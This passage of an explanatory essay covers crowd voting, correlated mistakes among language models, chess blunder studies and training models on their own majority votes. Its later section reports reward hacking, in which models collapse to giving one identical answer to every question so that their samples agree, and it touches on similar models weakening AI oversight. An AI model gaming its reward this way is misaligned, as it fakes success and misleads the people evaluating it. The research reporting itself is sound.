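Dietrich and Spiekermann later assumed instead that voters are independent once we fix the question, including its difficulty and any misleading evidence about it. This is easier to believe than complete independence, but it makes it harder to believe another of Condorcet's assumptions, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If the evidence on a question is misleading, most voters will probably get it wrong.

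They therefore replace that assumption with a weaker one, called a tendency to competence. For any positive number *r*, questions that voters get right with probability 1/2 + *r* must be at least as common as questions they get right with probability 1/2 − *r*. Suppose voters are right with probability 0.7 on 75 per cent of the questions and 0.3 on the other 25 per cent. This meets the condition, and each voter's average accuracy is again 60 per cent.

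The condition is enough because each question at 0.3 can be matched with one at 0.7. As an odd-sized group grows, the vote loses as much accuracy on the first as it gains on the second, so its average accuracy on the pair stays at one half. The vote improves on the remaining half of the questions, which are all at 0.7. Under these assumptions, overall accuracy rises from 0.60 with one voter to 0.64 with three and 0.71 with 11, and it approaches 0.75 rather than 1.

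The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first crowd doesn't meet it, because its members have a 0.2 chance of being right on some questions and a 0.8 chance on none, but voting still helps that crowd. Checking the condition would require knowing how accurate voters are on each type of question, which usually can't be determined from training data.

### Mistakes that people share

People who would have made different mistakes can start making the same ones after seeing each other's answers. In an experiment that Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, participants answered factual questions several times, and some could see other people's estimates between rounds. The participants who saw them became more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but the crowd did not become more accurate.

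A little copying can spoil a majority vote. Suppose each voter independently reaches the right answer with probability 0.6, then switches to a leader's answer with probability *c*. If the leader is wrong, the share of right votes in a large crowd is 0.6(1 − *c*), which falls below one half when *c* exceeds one sixth. Above that value, the majority always agrees with the leader, so the crowd is only as accurate as the leader. This can be an improvement if the leader is good, as the coaches were in the game against Carlsen.

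#### Blunders in the same position

Even players who never see each other's moves can make mistakes in the same positions. In chess endgames, researchers can identify mistakes exactly, because computers have solved every position with at most six pieces and stored the results in tablebases. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a win into a draw. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on a free chess server and 880,000 by top tournament players.

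The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time available. Even simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of legal moves and how many of them were blunders, were informative. Stronger players misplayed some positions more often than weaker ones did, so adding better players to the training data would not always correct a shared mistake.

Players blunder more often in difficult positions, so their errors are correlated. These errors harm a vote most when the players who err choose the same move, as they must if only one legal move is a blunder. Anderson and colleagues found that such positions were common in their data, but so were positions with only one good move, where players' mistakes can be spread across several moves.

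#### Common misconceptions

Human text also contains shared mistakes. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. We'd expect this if larger models are better at predicting human text, including the false beliefs in it.

Those models, such as GPT-3, are several generations old, and developers have since trained models to give more truthful answers. A newer model's training data may also include the TruthfulQA questions and answers. The original result is therefore better evidence about plain imitation than about the honesty of current systems.

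### Mistakes that language models share

Removing people's scattered mistakes should make models' remaining mistakes more alike. Suppose several models learn perfectly from the second crowd and decode greedily. Each gives the crowd's most common answer, so they all get the same 60 per cent of the questions wrong. The correlation in correctness was 0.25 between members of the crowd but is 1 between the models, so a vote among the models would be no better than any one of them.

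Real models differ more than this, but they make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their mistakes were random. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
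|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer when they erred, even after controlling for company and design.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two unrelated people would probably agree on wrong answers more often than chance. The figures therefore reflect the questions as well as the similarity of the models, but shared wrong answers harm a majority vote whatever their cause.

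*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports on 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most popular one. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100 per cent, depending on the question.

#### Allowing for accuracy and confidence

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) allow for this by comparing the models' actual agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would achieve. Their measure is

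(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Here *A* is the probability that the two models agree when each draws an answer from its own distribution, averaged over the questions. *E* is the expected agreement between two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. The measure is 0 if *A* equals *E* and positive if *A* is greater.

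Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If the real models agree with probability 0.85, the measure is about 0.57.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions made models only slightly more similar, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. It could come from learning the most common answers in similar text or from similar training afterwards.

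#### Nine models worth two votes

These measures don't show directly how much accuracy a vote loses, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates the loss for nine models from seven families. On three sets of 1,000 questions about how short texts relate to each other, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On a fourth set, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses. Kohli counted two models' errors as coinciding when both were wrong on the same question, even if their wrong answers differed.

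| Questions | Average correlation | Effective votes | Vote of all nine | Best single model | Predicted vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

At the correlation measured on MNLI, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference, but having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Althoubi similarly found that reasoning made one model's wrong answers more alike.

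The predictions in the last column account for difficulty by sorting questions by how much people disagreed about them. But a question that people find easy may be hard for every model, so some of the gap probably comes from difficulty that this method misses.

Kohli estimated that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three sets, about twice the figure for the models. This fits the idea that models lose much of the variety in human mistakes. But the comparison favours people, because the most common human answer counts as right by definition. If most people made the same mistake, the test would count their answer as right and a model's different answer as wrong.

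*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, but unequal accuracy may also matter. The studies of doctors found that weaker members can outvote a much better one even when their mistakes are not especially similar.

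#### When everyone agrees

When votes are correlated, agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer on 319 MNLI questions, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. If the votes had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, explain why someone who sees only the votes can't recognize a shared mistake. On questions with two options, a panel whose members are each right 70 per cent of the time splits exactly as often as one whose members are each right 30 per cent of the time. The votes therefore don't reveal which panel cast them, even when they are unanimous.

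Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent voters of the same accuracy would split. Too few splits can be a sign of correlated votes, once we have allowed for easy questions and unequal accuracy. But the comparison requires an estimate of the voters' accuracy, and it can show only that something is making them agree, not which answer is right.

### Asking people what others will say

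Correcting a shared mistake requires information that a plain vote lacks. In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed one way to get it, which is to ask each person for both an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. Their method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sydney gets 65 votes and Canberra 35. The people who say Sydney expect 90 per cent of the crowd to agree, because they know of no reason to doubt it. Those who say Canberra know the mistake is common, and expect 70 per cent to say Sydney.

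| | People | Predicted share for Sydney | Predicted share for Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say Sydney | 65 | 90% | 10% |
| Say Canberra | 35 | 70% | 30% |
| Average prediction | | 83% | 17% |
| Actual share | | 65% | 35% |

Canberra gets 35 per cent of the votes, more than the predicted 17 per cent, so the method chooses Canberra even though it lost the vote.

The method works here because the people who know the answer also know about the mistake, and it can fail if they don't. Suppose 60 people out of 100 solve a sum correctly and expect 90 per cent of the crowd to get the same result. The other 40 make a slip and expect only 30 per cent to get that result. The average prediction for the correct answer is 66 per cent, but only 60 per cent give it, so the method picks the wrong answer. A plain vote would have picked the right one.

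A record of chess games contains people's moves but not their predictions of other people's moves. Text sometimes contains both a person's own answer and their prediction of other people's answers, as when someone writes that many people wrongly believe Sydney is Australia's capital. A model would need to learn to treat that sentence as evidence for Canberra, and ordinary low-temperature sampling does not ensure that it will.

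In chess, ratings might provide a partial substitute. In the Maia example, the networks for players below 1500 predict a tempting pawn push, while the networks for stronger players predict the correct capture. A program could look for moves that become more popular as ratings rise. This would fail in positions that stronger players misplay more often than weaker players do.

### Letting the unsure abstain

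A vote may also improve if people who are likely to be wrong abstain. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) studies voters who first answer practice questions and learn after each one whether they were right. They vote on the final question only if their record makes them confident enough that they are right more than half the time.

In one simulation, half of the voters are right with probability 0.75 and half with probability 0.35. Each voter first answers 19 practice questions. Voters with no earlier information about their own ability and a moderate standard of confidence take part if they get at least 10 right. About 99 per cent of the stronger voters pass this test, but only about 9 per cent of the weaker ones do. With 50 voters, the majority would be right about 73 per cent of the time if everyone voted, and about 99 per cent of the time if those who failed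 the test abstained. A very strict standard makes the result worse, because even good voters rarely reach it.

Karge's proof assumes that voters are independent, so it does not cover shared mistakes. In the second crowd, each member is right 60 per cent of the time overall, so after enough practice nearly all of them would correctly conclude that they are right more often than not, and would vote. The crowd would still score 40 per cent.

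Feedback on each type of question would help more, because members could learn to abstain on the types they usually get wrong. But if everyone abstains, the group gives no answer, so the method works best when a few members know the answer and the others know they don't. Plain imitation has neither the record of past answers nor the feedback that this method needs.

### Finding sources with different mistakes

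Adding people helps if their mistakes differ from those already in the data. Suppose 60 per cent of the texts in a training set name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but only 5 per cent of texts by Australians do. If 20 per cent of the texts in a new training set came from Australians and the rest came from the original sources, 49 per cent would name Sydney, and a greedy model would answer Canberra. If any amount of text from the original sources were added instead, the model would still answer Sydney.

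It is hard to know which sources make different mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. A model's name or developer is therefore a poor guide to whether its mistakes differ from those of other models. Choosing well requires test questions with known answers, so that we can see where each source goes wrong.

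Giving better models more weight did not replace this variety. On MNLI, weighting each model by its accuracy on questions with known answers raised the vote's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7 per cent, presumably because it infers reliability from agreement between voters, so it can rate models as reliable because they share an error.

### Overruling the majority

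A program could look for signs that the majority is wrong instead of changing the voters. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three language models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, about a quarter. So always siding with the dissenter would do more harm than good.

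The researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to overrule the majority. Its inputs included whether the dissenter kept the same answer throughout, whether either side introduced new arguments, and another language model's ratings of the reasoning. Of the interventions that changed whether the final answer was right, 81.2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The researchers set the classifier's level of caution separately for each set of questions to get the largest gain, so it may do less well on new questions.

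When a language model read the debates and chose the answers, it corrected more mistakes, but it also overruled so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues think this happened because the model tended to miss the same things as the debaters. Their classifier partly avoids this problem, but it needs a record of each debate and must be trained on past questions with known answers. It also can't help when all three models make the same mistake, because there is no dissenting answer to choose.

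## How far the gain can go, and whether training on the vote extends it

On any single question, voting and low-temperature sampling pick the most popular of the crowd's answers, so even when people's mistakes are scattered, they can't produce an answer that nobody gave. At best, they remove every mistake that is less popular than the right answer. In the example of two crowds whose members were each right 60 per cent of the time, this ceiling was 80 per cent for one crowd and 40 per cent for the other. A trained model may sometimes favour a move that no demonstrator would play, but that comes from how the model generalizes, not from the vote.

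### Many choices in a row

The ceiling applies to each choice separately, and a chess game consists of many choices. Suppose each player blunders on 5 per cent of moves, independently of earlier moves. A player's chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is then 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If voting removes every blunder except in the 1 position in 100 where the most popular move is itself a blunder, the chance rises to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent.

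| Blunders per move | No blunder in 10 moves | In 40 moves | In 200 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 13% |

A small improvement in each choice can therefore make a large difference over a long task, and can also lead to a game that no demonstrator would have played. If the most popular move has a probability of 0.4 on every turn, as in Ben's position, the probability that one player chooses it 40 times in a row is about 1 in 8 million billion.

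The vote still picks moves that weak players often find. It removes a brilliant sacrifice that only a few players would see, just as it removes a rare blunder. Zhang and Malach compare the result to a "clean" 1500-rated player, one who doesn't make the scattered mistakes.

### Close to human play but better than it

A model whose outputs stay close to human data may still perform well above human level. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* disputes the claim that language models can't write superhuman text because they aim for unsurprising text. It cites Galton's ox, where an estimate from the middle of the crowd's guesses of the animal's weight was very accurate. A vote among chess moves is similar, because the move that wins the vote is the most typical one.

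A model can play much better than the people it imitates while departing only a little from their play. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution. It is zero if the two are identical. Suppose a model plays like people who blunder on 5 per cent of their moves, except that it never blunders and makes each of their other moves slightly more often. Its divergence from them is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 per move, which adds up to about 2 over 40 moves. If a model instead always plays the most common human move, and people choose that move with probability 0.4, the divergence is about 0.92 per move and 37 over the same 40 moves.

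The first model makes only moves that people make, at nearly the same rates, but it always plays a clean game, while people do so 13 per cent of the time. A model can therefore stay close to human data and still perform far above human level on a long task. This is an inference from the arithmetic, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. It doesn't apply to plain sampling from a perfect imitation, which performs only as well as the average demonstrator.

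### What the chess study claims

Zhang and colleagues expected that people worried about superintelligence might cite their work as evidence of a threat. They reply that denoising gives no evidence that a model can produce solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising", though they don't claim that models can't.

Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* describes generative models as a way to extract knowledge from a group, which fits the chess results well. It also treats the paper as evidence against artificial general intelligence. That goes too far, because the absence of new reasoning in a study of denoising is weak evidence of what other mechanisms can do.

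*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that training a model to predict people is enough, in principle, for it to surpass them. This argument depends on the model acquiring flexible, general skills. Denoising does not provide them, so the chess results neither support nor refute the argument.

### Five ways to surpass the people imitated

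An earlier essay, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), lists five ways an imitator could do better than people and separates denoising from the others.

| Route | How it works |
|---|---|
| Noise | The model gives a consistent answer where people's answers vary at random |
| Specialization | People write mostly about what they know, so the model answers like a specialist in every field |
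| Interpolation | The model combines what different people know |
| Priors | The model starts from different assumptions and finds a pattern that people missed |
| Tacit knowledge | The model learns judgements that people can make but not explain, and uses them in ways people can't |

Cunningham also distinguishes four standards for superhuman performance. A model can have a smaller error than the average person, than the average of everyone's answers, than the best person overall, or than whoever is best on each question. The third standard is close to transcendence as Zhang and colleagues define it. Cunningham argues that less noise and more specialization are enough for the first three, but that the fourth requires one of the other three routes.

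This is consistent with the limit on voting, at least for chess moves and multiple-choice answers. Averaged numbers can be an exception, because an average may be closer to the truth than any individual guess.

Interpolation, which Abreu and colleagues later called skill generalization, can give an answer that would get no votes. In Cunningham's model, the answer to a question is a sum of hidden numbers, some of them with a minus sign. Suppose the hidden numbers are 5, 2 and 1. One person has seen that 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, and can work out the second number. Another has also seen the total of 8, and that 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, and can work out the third. Neither can be sure of 5 − 2 − 1, but a model that learns from both can calculate it as 4 + 6 − 8 = 2.

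In Cunningham's hypothetical example for priors, a model trained on astronomical records picks up a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it would answer as an astronomer would, using the accepted theory. But if it were completing a record that began "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might follow the real cycle and be more accurate.

For tacit knowledge, Cunningham cites a study in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. This model learned from judgements of quality, which plain imitation does not use. He also wasn't sure that the human writers had the same goals as the raters.

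In 2023 he found little clear evidence of superhuman performance from imitation. One reason is that many tests use human answers as the standard, so a model that did better than people would lose marks. Newer systems don't settle the question, because developers no longer train reasoning models by imitation alone. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes rewards for correct answers as a central part of their training.

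### Training on the winner of the vote

Those rewards normally require a trusted answer to every training problem, which is expensive and becomes harder to obtain as the problems approach the limits of expert ability. A vote among the model's own samples can take the place of the trusted answer:

1. Sample several responses to a question.
2. Treat the most frequent final answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the others.
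4. Update the model so that rewarded responses become more probable, then start again with new samples.

This is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the updated model's votes are more accurate than the old ones, each round could improve on the last.

#### A single question

Ding works through the case of one question with two possible answers, A and B, when the model draws three samples. Let *p* be the probability of A. A sample that gives A earns the reward if at least one of the other two samples also gives A, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². A sample that gives B earns it with probability 1 − *p*². The first probability minus the second is 2*p* − 1.

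If *p* is 0.6, responses with answer A earn the reward 84 per cent of the time and those with answer B 64 per cent of the time, so training makes A more likely. If *p* is 0.4, training favours B. With the simplest update rule, the average push on the log-odds of A, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

Training on the vote pushes the model towards whichever answer is already most likely, and the push weakens as that answer's probability approaches 1. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result for any number of answers, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 even if that answer is wrong. Ding also cites Huang and colleagues, who describe self-improvement as a form of sharpening.

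On a single question, training on the vote mostly saves computation, because one sample from the trained model gives the answer that used to require a vote over many. If that answer is wrong, training lowers accuracy, just as greedy decoding does. Training can also do slightly worse than a large vote, because an unlucky early vote may push the model towards the second most likely answer.

Repeating the process adds nothing once the samples all agree. Many training methods compare each response's reward with its group's average, so a unanimous group produces no update, as Ding notes.

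#### Questions that share a method

A real model uses the same parameters for many questions, so training on one question can change the most likely answer to another. Suppose two questions require the same method, and any change in the model shifts the log-odds of the right answer equally on both. The right answer starts with probability 0.6 on the first question and 0.45 on the second. By Ding's formula, training on the first question raises the log-odds by 0.048, and training on the second lowers them by 0.025. Because the increase is larger, the right answer eventually becomes the most likely one on the second question too, although it would have lost a vote there before training.

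The same process can spread a mistake. If the right answer to the second question starts at 0.3, the downward push is 0.084, and the model ends up wrong on both questions.

### Gains without correct answers

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. They trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, the model generated 64 responses for the vote, and 32 of these were used in the update. The table shows the average accuracy of single responses before and after training.

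| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8% | 28.6 → 48.9% | 32.7 → 73.0% | 24.9 → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

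The gains were much larger on the first three benchmarks, which contain mathematics problems, than on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, and Mistral-Nemo, which is not in the table, fell from 0.8 per cent to zero on AIME 2024.

Some of the trained models did better than a vote among the original model's samples. As Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, the accuracy of a vote over 16 of its samples rose along with that of single responses. If training had only moved probability to answers already most likely, the vote's accuracy would have stayed about the same. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on the others. Both findings suggest that what a model learned on some questions changed its most likely answers to others.

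It is harder to tell how much of the gain depends on this. In Karan and Du's tests, lowering the temperature alone brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 69.0 per cent on MATH500, so sharpening may account for much of its gain, although the two teams used different settings. Ding also cites a finding that even random rewards can improve some models, and votes can't be the cause of that improvement.

The gains also depend on how well the model already suits the task, because the vote helps little when the model rarely finds the right answer. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 steps of this training raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 54.2 to 70.5 per cent on MATH500, but only from 2.2 to 5.2 per cent on SynLogic, a set of logic problems.

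### Full agreement on wrong answers

Zuo and colleagues suggest that their method could allow "unbounded lifelong learning". Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer and found that the improvement could reverse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 responses per problem, and tested it on other competition problems. At its peak, each trained version was about twice as accurate as the original model. For two of the training sets, this peak was about as high as the peak from training on the correct answers.

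On the third set, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. Training on the correct answers kept improving the model after that point. Accuracy also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues trained on MATH, one of the other sets, for more than two passes through the data.

The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward because the responses to each question agree. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

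*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-3B gave "0" as its final answer to two different science problems, even though its reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams of sucrose and a formula for a wheel's maximum speed.

If a model's votes are wrong from the start, training on them can also fail without the model giving the same answer to every question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, a set of competition problems on which almost none of its votes were right. Agreement among its responses rose to nearly 100 per cent, while its accuracy fell to zero. In a separate test on AMC, drawing more responses per question made training more stable, but more responses can't correct a wrong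 majority.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

Ding tries to explain a puzzling result from a 2026 study by He and colleagues, who are not the team behind *Minority Sentinel*. In that study, training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more, even though more data usually makes training safer.

In Ding's simplified model, each problem has its own parameter, and a shared parameter pushes the answers to all problems in the same direction. With *N* problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. When *N* is large, the answers therefore take longer to settle on each problem's majority answer, and a small shared bias has more time to grow. If this bias grows large enough before the answers settle, all the problems end up with the same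 answer.

Ding simulated this with the initial majority answer right on 80 per cent of the problems. With one choice of settings, the tipping point was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its starting level in a run with fewer problems and fell to chance in a run with more. The shared push had less effect on problems where the model was already confident, so a confident enough model never collapsed, however many problems there were.

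Experiments with a small neural network partly supported the theory. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding built one version that ran the network on both orderings of the two halves and subtracted the results, which cancels any bias shared by all inputs. This version collapsed only when Ding added a shared bias back. The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Forecasts based on the network's initial state were right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse.

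### Information from outside the vote

Ding also added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across all problems. This stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

Other remedies use information that the vote lacks. Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when its accuracy peaks. This preserves the gain but doesn't extend it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and proposes giving more weight to responses that pass a check with a tool.

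*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) replaced some of the wrong majority answers with correct ones during training. This substantially reduced collapse when the questions to correct were chosen well, but the most successful selection method required knowing which votes were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when training works without correct answers as unsettled.
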